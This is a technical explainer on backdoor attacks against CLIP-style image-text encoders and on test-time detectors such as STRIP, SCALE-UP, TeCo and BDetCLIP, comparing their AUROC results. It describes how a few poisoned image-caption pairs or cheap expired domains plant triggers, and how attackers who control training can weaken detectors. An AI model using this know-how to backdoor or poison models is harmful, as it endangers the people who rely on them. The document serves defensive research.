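# Detecting backdoor-triggered images at inference in vision-language encoders

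## Backdoored image-text encoders and what a detector has to do

A vision-language encoder turns images and texts into vectors, called embeddings, in one shared space, so that the embeddings of a photograph and a sentence describing it lie close together. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. People use it to classify images, search photo collections, filter training data, and encode images for models that answer questions about them.

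A backdoor is a behavior that an attacker plants in a model during training and that appears only when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. A backdoored encoder handles ordinary images about as well as a clean one, but adding the trigger to a photo of a dog moves its embedding close to those of a different class, the target class, which the attacker chose beforehand. A test-time detector is a procedure for catching triggered images as they arrive, without changing the encoder.

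### How CLIP scores an image

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) trained the two together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Each training step computes the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two embeddings) of every image with every caption in a batch of $N$ pairs. Training raises this similarity for the $N$ true pairs and lowers it for the $N^2-N$ mismatched ones.

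No list of classes enters into this. To classify an image, the user writes one caption per class, usually from a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", and looks for the caption whose embedding lies closest to that of the image. This is zero-shot classification, because it needs no labeled examples of the classes. Write $\phi(x,t)$ for the cosine similarity of image $x$ and text $t$, and $T(i)$ for the caption of class $i$. With $c$ classes, the probability of class $i$ is

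$$p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\phi(x,T(i))/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{c}\exp(\phi(x,T(j))/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature that the model learns in training. Radford and colleagues did not let $1/\tau$ rise above 100. Take that value, three classes, and some invented but plausible cosines for a photo of a dog, first clean and then with a trigger whose target class is "banana":

| Caption | Clean: cosine | Clean: probability | Triggered: cosine | Triggered: probability |
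|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a dog. | 0.27 | 98.2% | 0.22 | 0.01% |
| A photo of a cat. | 0.23 | 1.8% | 0.20 | under 0.01% |
| A photo of a banana. | 0.18 | 0.01% | 0.31 | 99.99% |

A lead of 0.04 in cosine is enough to bring the top probability close to 1, so high confidence does not indicate a trigger. The probabilities also depend only on the differences between cosines, so adding 0.05 to all three would leave them unchanged. Using the probabilities alone therefore discards information about how well the image matched any of the texts.

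### How a few poisoned pairs plant the backdoor

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to study backdoors in this kind of model, and their recipe is simple. The attacker picks a target class and collects captions that mention it from the training data. The attacker then takes unrelated images $x_i$, pastes the same small checkerboard $bd$ onto each, and pairs them with those captions:

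$$\mathcal{P}=\{(x_i\oplus bd,\ c) : c\in \text{caption set}\}$$

These pairs go into the training data, and the victim trains as usual. The patch measured 16×16 pixels on a 224×224 image, less than 1% of its area.

Because the poisoned images share only the patch and their captions share only the target class, linking the two is an easy way to lower the training loss. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, describe the result as a learned spurious co-occurrence between trigger and label.

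The variety of captions matters too. If every poisoned image had the same caption, training could just as easily move that caption's embedding toward the images and leave the image encoder unchanged. With many captions, it is simpler to move the image embeddings. A later paper, *Beyond Native Success* (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, 2026), supports this with an experiment that rebuilt the attack on CIFAR-10 and swapped encoders between a poisoned and a clean model. The poisoned image encoder with the clean text encoder still sent 99.99% of triggered images to the target class. The clean image encoder with the poisoned text encoder sent 9.9%, which is chance level for the dataset's ten classes.

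When an image contains the trigger, a backdoored encoder's embedding depends mostly on the trigger and little on the rest of the picture, even though the original content is still plainly visible. Much of the work on detection starts from this fact. In Carlini and Terzis's model, two random clean images had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, while two images with the trigger had 0.78. Bansal and colleagues compared 500 ImageNet photos with copies that carried a trigger. The average distance between photo and copy corresponds to a cosine of 0.80 in a clean model and 0.19 in the poisoned model.

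An attacker needs to poison only a small fraction of the training pairs. Carlini and Terzis poisoned 300 of the 3 million pairs in the Conceptual Captions dataset, or 0.01%, and reached an attack success rate (the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class) of about 50%. On the same dataset, Bansal and colleagues reached 95% with 75 poisoned pairs, 98% with 300 and 99.9% with 1,500. They trained for 64 epochs in batches of 128, while Carlini and Terzis trained for 30 epochs in batches of 1,024, but neither team tested whether this explains the gap. The 0.01% figure is therefore best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate. It is still far below the roughly 1% that Carlini and Terzis cite for earlier attacks in which the poisoned images keep correct labels.

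This is partly because the attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned pairs than on their share of the dataset. When Carlini and Terzis kept the number at 300 and varied the dataset from 50,000 pairs to 3 million, the attack worked about equally well. With 75 poisoned pairs, it began to weaken when the dataset exceeded a million pairs. The same rule seems to hold for language models, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). A plausible reason is that the trigger is a single, nearly constant feature, which a model can learn from far fewer examples than it needs to learn what dogs look like.

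Contrastively trained models also learn backdoors quickly. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) observe in *Better Safe than Sorry* that one pass over the poisoned pairs can be enough, while an ordinary supervised classifier needs several. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, they could no longer separate poisoned pairs from clean ones after the first epoch.

Getting poisoned image-caption pairs into a training set is cheap. Large image-text datasets are mostly lists of web addresses, and some of the domains have expired. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M. Buying a domain gives an attacker control of the images but not the captions, so the attacker has to look for addresses whose captions already suit the target. Carlini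 and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind, but backdoors can also arise by accident. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found an unintentional backdoor in Conceptual Captions that a popular open model from the OpenCLIP project had learned.

An attacker can also fine-tune a published model on poisoned pairs and upload it again, without tampering with the original training data. Bansal and colleagues did this to OpenAI's CLIP, using 500,000 pairs of which 1,500 were poisoned. The attack success rate was 94.6%, and accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell from 59.6% to 58.4%. With so small a drop, a user who downloaded the model and checked its accuracy would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor.

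### Kinds of trigger

Niu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BDetCLIP*, write a triggered image as

$$x^{*}=(1-\mathcal{M})\odot x+\mathcal{M}\odot\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the trigger pattern, $\mathcal{M}$ is a mask that sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A patch trigger has a mask equal to one inside a small area and zero elsewhere. A blended trigger has a mask with a low value everywhere, so that the pattern lies over the whole picture like a faint reflection. A warped trigger adds no pattern at all and instead bends the image slightly, in a fixed way. A sample-specific trigger is a faint perturbation that the attacker computes anew for each image, so that no two triggered images share the same altered pixels.

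Patch, blended and warped triggers all work on CLIP. With 1,500 poisoned pairs, Bansal and colleagues measured attack success rates of 99.9%, 99.5% and 99.2% respectively. When they put a patch on images whose captions already named the target class, so that no caption was wrong, the attack succeeded 83.6% of the time. A method for finding poisoned examples during training picked out only 3 of the 1,500. Even someone who has the training data therefore can't be sure of finding the poisoned examples by screening it.

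Different kinds of triggers act through different parts of the encoder. *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) split image embeddings into the contributions of the network's parts. It found that patch triggers acted mainly through attention heads in the last layer, the units that weigh regions of the image against each other. Triggers spread over the whole image acted mainly through the multi-layer perceptrons, the other main building block, in several late layers. A detector that does well on patch triggers may therefore do badly on blended triggers, which cover the whole image, so a fair test has to include both. Optimized triggers are even harder to detect. The attacker computes them so that triggered images have embeddings like those of real images or captions of the target class, and *BadCLIP++* (2026) found that test-time detectors performed close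 to chance on them.

### The task and what the defender has to work with

A detector takes an image $x$ and a suspect encoder and computes a score $s(x)$, with higher values meaning more suspicious. It then compares the score with a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\Gamma(x)=\begin{cases}1\ (\text{flag}) & \text{if } s(x)>\epsilon\\ 0\ (\text{pass}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Some published methods flag low scores instead of high ones, which only reverses the sign. Niu and colleagues define a good detector as one that rarely flags clean images and rarely passes triggered ones. The defender does not know the trigger or the target class, and usually does not know whether the encoder has a backdoor. If it has none, every flag is a false alarm.

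Test-time detection is one defense among several. A developer can also train in a way that resists poisoning, fine-tune a suspect model to remove the backdoor, or try to determine from the model itself whether it has one. Fine-tuning is worth considering first for anyone able to do it. Bansal and colleagues cut the success rate of a patch attack from 99.9% to 10.5% by fine-tuning on 100,000 clean image-caption pairs. Fine-tuning on 50,000 labeled images reduced it to zero, but produced a classifier for one particular set of classes.

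Many users are not in that position. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, point to people who download encoders of uncertain origin because training their own costs too much. Niu and colleagues add people who can access a model only through an API. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, describe a frozen encoder inside a larger system whose operator has neither the encoder's weights nor any images known to be clean.

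What a defender can compute depends on what is to hand:

- Image embeddings only. The defender can alter the image and measure how far its embedding moves. Huang and colleagues' detector gets by on the image encoder and the single image under test.
- The text encoder as well. Now the defender can compare the image with any sentence. Niu and colleagues rely on this, as does the method in *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP*.
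- A reference set, meaning a small collection of images known to be clean. It can serve to set the threshold, or as a standard of comparison for new images. The catch is that detectors built on such auxiliary data depend heavily, as Huang and colleagues note, on how closely it resembles the encoder's own training data.
- A second model. If it comes from a different source it is unlikely to share the backdoor, so a disagreement between the two about an image is informative.
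- Attention maps or weights. With these the defender can look inside the encoder, as He and colleagues did, and count how many attention heads behave abnormally on a given image.

Like Niu and colleagues, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy call their method "black box". Both methods need embeddings, however, so neither would work with a service that returns only a class name.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose someone runs a detector at a fixed threshold on 100 triggered and 1,000 clean images, with these (invented) results:

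| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered images | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean images | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of triggered images that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates a detector without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a random triggered image gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. The 100 triggered and 1,000 clean images form 100,000 such pairs, so if the triggered image scores higher in 97,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.97. A value of 0.5 is chance and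 1 is perfect. Most papers in this field report AUROC as their main metric, although it does not measure how many false alarms an operator should expect at the threshold in use.

Attack success rate describes the encoder, alone or with a defense, and is easily confused with the detector's own figures. Bansal and colleagues count only triggered images from outside the target class, because if the target is "banana", classifying a picture of a banana correctly doesn't show that the trigger worked. Suppose the encoder assigns 98 of the 100 triggered images above to the target class, and the other two are among the ten that the detector missed. Eight attacks then succeed despite the detector, so the attack success rate falls from 98% to 8%. The two failed attacks do no harm, but they still lower the detector's true positive rate because it missed them.

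Papers on other defenses often report only the attack success rate after the defense is applied, without detection rates. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), which detects poisoned examples in training data, reports both. It gives true positive rate, false positive rate and AUROC for detection, and attack success rate for the model after retraining on the remaining data. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy paint over suspicious regions of an image instead of rejecting it, and they report attack success rates as low as 1.05%. That figure measures how often the attack survives the repair, and a true positive rate can't be derived from it.

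## Checking whether the predicted label survives changes to the image

If the trigger largely determines a triggered image's embedding, damage to the rest of the picture should affect the prediction less than it would for a clean image. The oldest test-time detectors therefore alter the incoming image, classify the altered copies and check how the predictions change. Four of them, STRIP, SCALE-UP, TeCo and PatchProcessing, date from 2019 to 2023 and were developed for ordinary image classifiers, which have a fixed list of classes. They also work on CLIP when it does zero-shot classification. More recent papers on CLIP use them mainly as baselines.

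### STRIP and SCALE-UP: flagging predictions that hold

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, proposed laying other pictures over the image. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw $N$ clean images from a reference set and blend each one with the incoming image, which gives $N$ double exposures.
2. Classify each double exposure and compute the entropy of its class probabilities, $H_n=-\sum_i p_{n,i}\log_2 p_{n,i}$. This is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same share.
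3. Average the $N$ entropies to get $H(x)$.
4. Flag the image if $H(x)$ is below a threshold.

Blending two clean photos produces an image with two half-visible objects, so the predicted probabilities should spread over several classes. If one of the photos has a trigger that still works after blending, nearly all the probability should go to the target class. The average entropy measures how confident the predictions are, not whether they agree. Ten fully confident predictions would give an average entropy of zero whether they were all for the same class or for ten different ones.

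STRIP assumes that the trigger works on any image, and that it still works at reduced strength with another picture on top. Both assumptions held in the original experiments. With a small patch trigger on CIFAR-10, the lowest entropy among 2,000 clean images was 0.029, and the highest among 2,000 triggered ones was below 0.00000001. STRIP also made no errors when the trigger was a large cartoon laid over the whole image at 70% transparency, although the gap was small (0.0035 for the lowest clean image against 0.0024 for the highest triggered one). Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP may miss triggers that work only on images of certain classes.

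Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, multiply the pixel values instead. Pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and anything that would exceed 1 stays at 1. The score is the share of multiplied copies that keep the original label:

$$\mathrm{SPC}(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}\mathbb{1}\{C(n\cdot x)=C(x)\},\qquad S=\{3,5,7,9,11\}$$

Here $C$ is the classifier, and a high score is suspicious. At a factor of 11, every pixel value above 0.09 turns white, so little of the photo remains. But a black-and-white checkerboard stays the same, because 0 stays 0 and 1 stays 1. SCALE-UP assumes that triggers in general tolerate amplification better than ordinary image content does. It needs only the predicted labels, but with five factors the score can take just six values, which leaves few thresholds to choose from.

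Guo and colleagues support this with a theorem that models the network as a kernel regression, in which the prediction for an image is an average of the training labels, with more weight on similar images. Under this model, amplified triggered images keep the target label as the number of poisoned examples approaches the number of clean ones. Attacks on CLIP are far from meeting this condition, since they poison well under 1% of the pairs. But the effect seems to hold at lower poisoning rates too. At a rate of 0.4% on CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP still had an AUROC above 0.95 on triggered images that fooled the classifier.

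Clean images of some classes also keep their label under amplification, and these cause false alarms. A second version of SCALE-UP corrects for this with the typical score of each class, which Guo and colleagues estimated from 100 clean images per class. The correction raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 0.928 to 0.933. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it would require 100,000 clean images.

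### TeCo and PatchProcessing: triggers that break

TeCo, from Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, allows for triggers that survive some kinds of damage and fail under others. It applies 15 standard corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, at severities from 1 to 5. For each corruption it records the lowest severity at which the predicted label changes, or 6 if the label never changes. The score is the standard deviation of these numbers, and a high value is suspicious. With five corruptions and invented results:

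| Corruption | Clean image: label changes at | Triggered image: label changes at |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 3 | 1 |
| Blur | 4 | 2 |
| Fog | 3 | 6 (never) |
| Contrast | 4 | 6 (never) |
| Pixelation | 4 | 6 (never) |
| **Standard deviation** | **0.5** | **2.2** |

TeCo needs no clean images to compute the score. Liu and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold of 1, without any data to tune it, and classified about 79% of images correctly. TeCo assumes that a clean image withstands all corruptions about equally well, while a triggered one does not. A trigger sturdy enough to preserve the label under every corruption would defeat the method, because every entry in the list would be six and the standard deviation would be zero, the least suspicious score possible.

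Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, designed their detector for vision transformers, networks that cut an image into squares and process them as a sequence. PatchProcessing applies two kinds of change, each over many random trials. One drops some of the squares, and the other shuffles them. Let $F_d(x)$ and $F_s(x)$ be the number of trials in which dropping and shuffling change the label. The detector flags an image if

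$$F_d(x)>k_d\quad\text{or}\quad F_s(x)<k_s$$

The two inequalities point in opposite directions because they target different triggers. Dropping almost half of a CIFAR-10 image reduces a vision transformer's accuracy only slightly, but dropping the square that contains a patch trigger disables the backdoor. Images with patch triggers therefore change label unusually often, whereas STRIP flags images whose labels change unusually rarely. Shuffling scrambles the objects in a photo, but a blended trigger covers the whole image and remains recognizable in pieces, so images with blended triggers change label unusually rarely.

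On a vision transformer, PatchProcessing detected 90.1% of patch-triggered CIFAR-10 images and wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean ones. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it detected 95.8% but wrongly flagged 35% of clean images. For a trigger that imitates a reflection, it detected between 84% and 91% of triggered images on three datasets. The method is much less reliable on convolutional networks, the older type of image model. On one such network, it detected only 5.1% of reflection triggers in Tiny ImageNet. This matters for CLIP because its image encoder can be either type.

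### What happens on CLIP

Niu and colleagues ran STRIP, SCALE-UP and TeCo on backdoored CLIP models as baselines for BDetCLIP, their own detector. In most of the tests they fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP with as many clean and poisoned pairs as Bansal and colleagues had used, and put the trigger on 30% of the test images. They used 64 overlay images for STRIP and, to save time, 12 corruptions for TeCo. The AUROCs for patch and blended triggers, in that order, were:

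| Image encoder, test set and target class | STRIP | SCALE-UP | TeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, ant | 0.597 / 0.215 | 0.740 / 0.670 | 0.934 / 0.974 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, banana | 0.772 / 0.111 | 0.737 / 0.692 | 0.827 / 0.954 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, basketball | 0.527 / 0.273 | 0.741 / 0.715 | 0.818 / 0.929 |
| ResNet-50, Food101, baklava | 0.893 / 0.244 | 0.768 / 0.671 | 0.834 / 0.949 |
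| ResNet-50, Caltech101, dalmatian | 0.868 / 0.672 | 0.632 / 0.585 | 0.637 / 0.913 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet, ant | 0.527 / 0.025 | 0.652 / 0.875 | 0.714 / 0.969 |
| Trained from scratch on Conceptual Captions, ImageNet, banana | 0.061 / 0.005 | 0.651 / 0.627 | 0.779 / 0.782 |

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer. Niu and colleagues also tested two attacks that put the same triggers on images whose captions already named the target class. With a ResNet-50 encoder and "ant" as the target class, the average AUROC across all four attacks was 0.421 for STRIP, 0.716 for SCALE-UP and 0.945 for TeCo.

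TeCo is clearly the best of the three and often very good on blended triggers, but it is weaker on patch triggers. On Caltech101 its average falls to 0.775, almost entirely because it scores 0.637 on the patch trigger. A patch that survives most corruptions would produce this result, for the reason given above, but Niu and colleagues did not publish the severities needed to confirm this. TeCo also does worse on the model they trained from scratch.

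SCALE-UP's detection performance is mediocre in nearly every setting. The checkerboard argument suggests that it should detect patch triggers better than blended ones. It does so by a small margin on the ResNet-50 models, but on ViT-B/32 it detects blended triggers better.

STRIP, SCALE-UP and TeCo all failed to detect a sample-specific trigger on CLIP, with AUROCs of 0.351, 0.515 and 0.496 respectively. Guo and colleagues had measured an AUROC of about 0.95 for SCALE-UP against the same attack on ordinary classifiers, so success on those classifiers does not reliably predict success on CLIP.

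### Why overlaying can reverse the score

Most of STRIP's AUROCs on blended triggers are far below chance. At an AUROC of 0.005, the triggered image has higher entropy than the clean one in 199 out of 200 random pairs, so STRIP separates the two groups almost perfectly but flags the clean images as triggered.

The true positive rate can't fall as the false positive rate rises, so at a false positive rate $f$ it is at most $\mathrm{AUROC}/(1-f)$. If an operator accepts false alarms on 5% of clean images, STRIP catches at most 0.5% of triggered images when its AUROC is 0.005 and at most 2.6% when it is 0.025, so it flags a smaller share of triggered images than of clean ones.

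The likely cause is that overlaying breaks the trigger. Take a blended trigger $\Delta$ that makes up 20% of the image, so that $x^*=0.8x+0.2\Delta$, and lay a clean photo $z$ over it with equal weight:

$$0.5x^*+0.5z=0.4x+0.1\Delta+0.5z$$

The trigger now has half the strength it had in training, and a second photo interferes with it everywhere. An opaque patch also loses half its strength, but it started at 100% and still contributes 50% of the value of each pixel it covers, so it is much more likely to keep working.

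A broken trigger alone would not reverse the ranking. If the trigger simply stopped mattering, triggered and clean images would have similar entropies and the AUROC would be near 0.5. Something has to push the entropy of triggered images above that of clean ones, and there are two plausible candidates. The remains of the pattern cover both photos and make them harder to recognize. The weakened trigger may also still move the embedding part of the way toward the target class, so that three classes end up with similar cosines. Suppose the original photo shows a dog, the overlay shows a car and the target is "banana". With invented cosines and the temperature from the earlier example ($1/\tau=100$):

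| Double exposure of a car and | Cosine: dog | Cosine: car | Cosine: banana | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a clean dog photo | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| a dog photo with a patch trigger | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.28 | under 0.01 |
| a dog photo with a blended trigger | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.41 |

STRIP would rank the patched image as most suspicious, then the clean photo, then the image with the blended trigger. This explanation is a conjecture for CLIP, because Niu and colleagues report AUROCs but not the entropies used to compute them.

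Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021), in *MISA*, examined individual double exposures on smaller classifiers and found that the model no longer predicted the target class for many of them. In one case the overlay was white where the trigger sat, and adding the two images canceled the trigger out. In other cases the model predicted a class that matched neither picture nor the target. For some triggers placed over the main object, triggered images had higher entropy than clean ones. Across 132 backdoored traffic-sign classifiers with fixed triggers, STRIP's average true positive rate was 26%, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. Gao and colleagues had reported no errors on the same dataset, but they tested only one trigger on one model.

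### Why the defender can't just flip the score

Flagging high entropy instead of low would turn an AUROC of 0.005 into 0.995. But it would also turn 0.772, STRIP's result for the patch trigger with the banana target, into 0.228. Whether to flag high or low entropy depends on the trigger, which the defender doesn't know.

STRIP's scores also vary widely within a single type of trigger. With the same target class and a patch trigger, it scored 0.772 on the fine-tuned CLIP and 0.061 on the model trained from scratch. With blended triggers and ResNet-50 encoders, it scored 0.244 on Food101 and 0.672 on Caltech101. Before these tests on CLIP, Liu and colleagues ran STRIP against one attack whose trigger pattern varies with the image, and measured 0.283 with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 but 0.944 with a transformer on a 200-class version of ImageNet.

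A reference set of clean images shows what entropy is normal, but not whether triggered images fall above or below it. A defender with access to the weights could plant a backdoor in a copy of the encoder and see which way the score moves, but the result might hold only for that trigger. Averages over attacks also hide the problem. STRIP's average of 0.421 for the ant target looks slightly worse than guessing, but it combines values around 0.6 for patch triggers with values around 0.2 for blended ones.

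An attacker who controls the training, not just some of the data, can also manipulate the detection scores. Guo and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to stop assigning triggered images to the target class once they were amplified, and SCALE-UP's AUROC fell to 0.467. However, a little random noise then disabled the trigger. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers to respond to corruption in the same way with and without the trigger. For a sample-specific trigger on CIFAR-10, this lowered TeCo's AUROC from 0.868 to 0.591, while the attack success rate only fell from 97% to 92%. On two other datasets, TeCo's AUROC was still about 0.91 under the same attack, so the attack does not evade TeCo reliably.

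One remedy is to flag both unusually high and unusually low scores. This catches a reversed trigger as long as its scores are extreme, but the two sides have to share the allowance for false alarms. An operator who tolerates a 5% false-alarm rate can give each side only 2.5%, and will miss more triggered images than one who knew which side to check.

PatchProcessing comes closest to this because it uses two tests, one that flags images whose label changes too often and one that flags images whose label changes too rarely. Doan and colleagues set the thresholds so that each test flags roughly the most extreme 10% of clean images, which means the two together can wrongly flag up to 20%. Huang and colleagues later ran PatchProcessing on two convolutional encoders trained on images alone, with a plain white square as the trigger. It caught 84% of triggered images on one encoder and 75% on the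 other, with false positive rates of 23% and 25% respectively.

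## Comparing an image with descriptive and unrelated text

Niu and colleagues attribute the weak results of STRIP, SCALE-UP and TeCo on CLIP partly to the fact that these methods make little use of the text encoder. Their detector, BDetCLIP, keeps the image fixed and varies the text. For every class, it measures how much better the image matches a description of that class than a caption with an irrelevant sentence attached. BDetCLIP flags the image if the sum of these differences over all classes is unusually small.

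### How BDetCLIP computes its score

The defender needs a list of classes, access to both of CLIP's encoders and a language model to write the texts. The procedure has five steps:

1. For each class, the language model writes several sentences describing what members of the class look like or do.
2. For each class, the language model also writes one short sentence that has nothing to do with the class. The defender puts it after the usual caption, "A photo of a {label}."
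3. The text encoder embeds all of these texts, and the defender averages the embeddings of the descriptions of each class.
4. When an image arrives, the defender computes its cosine similarity with the average description of each class and with the caption that has the unrelated sentence attached, and subtracts the second from the first.
5. The defender adds up the differences over all classes and flags the image if the total is below a threshold, which Niu and colleagues set with a small number of clean images.

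The first three steps happen once, before any image arrives.

Niu and colleagues used GPT-4 to write both the descriptive and the unrelated text. For the descriptive text, they asked which attributes help identify a class and ruled out empty statements, such as that goldfish are living things. They also included a sample answer describing a goldfish's color, body shape, fins, scales and swimming behavior. For the unrelated text, they used a much shorter prompt requesting a random sentence of at most 10 words. For goldfish, GPT-4 wrote "The bright sun cast shadows on the bustling city street."

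In the paper's terminology, the descriptions are "benign" and the captions with unrelated sentences are "malignant". The term "malignant" is misleading because these texts come from the defender and have nothing to do with the attack.

Write $\bar S_y$ for the average embedding of the descriptions of class $y$, and $R_y$ for the caption of that class followed by the unrelated sentence. With $\phi$ for cosine similarity as before, the score is

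$$\Omega(x)=\sum_{y}\Big[\phi(x,\bar S_y)-\phi(x,R_y)\Big]$$

The sum runs over all classes because the defender doesn't know what the image really shows, and the predicted class may be the attacker's choice. Here is an example with three classes and invented numbers, for a photo of a dog without and with a trigger whose target class is "banana":

| Class | Clean: description | Clean: caption + unrelated | Clean: difference | Triggered: description | Triggered: caption + unrelated | Triggered: difference |
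|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.300 | 0.240 | 0.060 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.000 |
| Cat | 0.220 | 0.200 | 0.020 | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.005 |
| Banana | 0.160 | 0.150 | 0.010 | 0.275 | 0.270 | 0.005 |
| **Total** | | | **0.090** | | | **0.010** |

With a threshold of 0.05, BDetCLIP passes the clean photo and flags the triggered one. The triggered photo matches "banana" best under both kinds of text, but the score gives that match no special weight. BDetCLIP therefore doesn't need the target class as an input and doesn't identify it.

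### The whole score is one dot product

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product after scaling both to length 1. Let $v$ be the image's embedding scaled in this way, and let $d_y$ and $r_y$ be the scaled embeddings of the average description and of the caption with the unrelated sentence. Then $v$ is the same in every term of the sum, and it can be taken outside:

$$\Omega(x)=\sum_y (v\cdot d_y-v\cdot r_y)=v\cdot w,\qquad w=\sum_y (d_y-r_y)$$

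The vector $w$ depends only on the texts and the text encoder, so a defender can compute it once and score every later image with a single dot product. Niu and colleagues write their algorithm as a loop over the classes, which gives the same result.

For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this replaces 2,000 similarity calculations per image with one. That reduces total computation only slightly, since encoding the image still takes billions of operations. BDetCLIP is fast mainly because it encodes each image once, while TeCo encodes dozens of corrupted copies. Niu and colleagues found that BDetCLIP took about 3 minutes to process 50,000 images and TeCo took more than 10 hours. If a service already encodes its images, detection adds almost no computation. An operator who has kept the embeddings of a photo collection could score them all without reopening the photos.

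Dividing $w$ by the number of classes gives the average embedding of the descriptions minus the average embedding of the captions with an unrelated sentence. BDetCLIP is therefore a linear classifier, because it measures how far an image lies along one fixed direction in the embedding space and flags images beyond a threshold. Such classifiers are usually fitted to examples of clean and triggered images, but BDetCLIP gets its direction from text alone. This is useful because the defender has no triggered images to learn from, though the direction is not guaranteed to work well for a particular backdoor.

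### Results on simple and sample-specific triggers

Niu and colleagues ran BDetCLIP on the same backdoored models as STRIP, SCALE-UP and TeCo, mostly OpenAI's CLIP fine-tuned on 500,000 image-caption pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. They gave the poisoned images the template caption of the target class, except in the two attacks on images whose captions already named it, where they left the captions unchanged. The triggered 30% of the test images came to 15,000 of 50,000 for ImageNet, 7,575 of 25,250 for Food101 and 740 of 2,465 for Caltech101. BDetCLIP's AUROCs in the 2024 preprint were:

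| Image encoder, test set and target class | Patch | Blended | Patch, captions unchanged | Blended, captions unchanged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, ant | 0.990 | 0.943 | 0.979 | 0.942 | 0.964 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, banana | 0.930 | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.991 | 0.946 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, basketball | 0.984 | 0.932 | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| ResNet-50, Food101, baklava | 0.941 | 0.977 | | | 0.959 |
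| ResNet-50, Caltech101, dalmatian | 0.977 | 0.989 | | | 0.983 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet, ant | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.903 | 0.972 | 0.942 |

On a CLIP model trained from scratch on Conceptual Captions, BDetCLIP scored 0.928 on the patch trigger, 0.966 on the blended trigger and 0.896 on an attack with unchanged captions. It scored 0.927 on the sample-specific trigger, on which STRIP, SCALE-UP and TeCo did no better than chance.

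TeCo is sometimes slightly better on blended triggers, for example scoring 0.974 against BDetCLIP's 0.943 with ResNet-50 and the ant target. But BDetCLIP's worst result on these triggers was much better, an AUROC of 0.896, while TeCo fell to 0.637 on the patch trigger in Caltech101 and STRIP to 0.005. The direction of BDetCLIP's score was also consistent in these tests, with triggered images below clean ones, whereas STRIP's can reverse.

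Niu and colleagues repeated the ImageNet tests with triggers on 50% and 70% of the images. The averages changed by no more than 0.001, which is unsurprising because AUROC doesn't depend on how common triggered images are. The test is therefore of little use for predicting performance in a service where perhaps one image in a million has a trigger, and where nearly all flags could be false alarms even at a high AUROC.

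The ViT-B/32 results may cover only one target class, the ant class discussed above. The preprint also reports a ViT-B/32 test with "banana" as the target on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photos for the same classes, but the encoder is probably mislabeled. BDetCLIP's AUROCs in that test, 0.930 for the patch trigger and 0.932 for the blended one, are identical to its results on the original ImageNet with ResNet-50. The other three detectors' results are also within 0.02 of their ResNet-50 results.

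Niu and colleagues also adapted the unrelated texts to Bai and colleagues' BadCLIP, which plants its backdoor through learned text prompts, and reached 0.977.

### Do triggered images ignore the text?

In *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting*, the ICML version of the work, Niu, He and colleagues (2025) explain the method by the finding that triggered images are "insensitive" to changes in the class descriptions. The reasoning is that a trigger is a simple pixel pattern with no meaning. An embedding dominated by the trigger contains little about the picture's content, so it should match a good description and a spoiled one about equally well.

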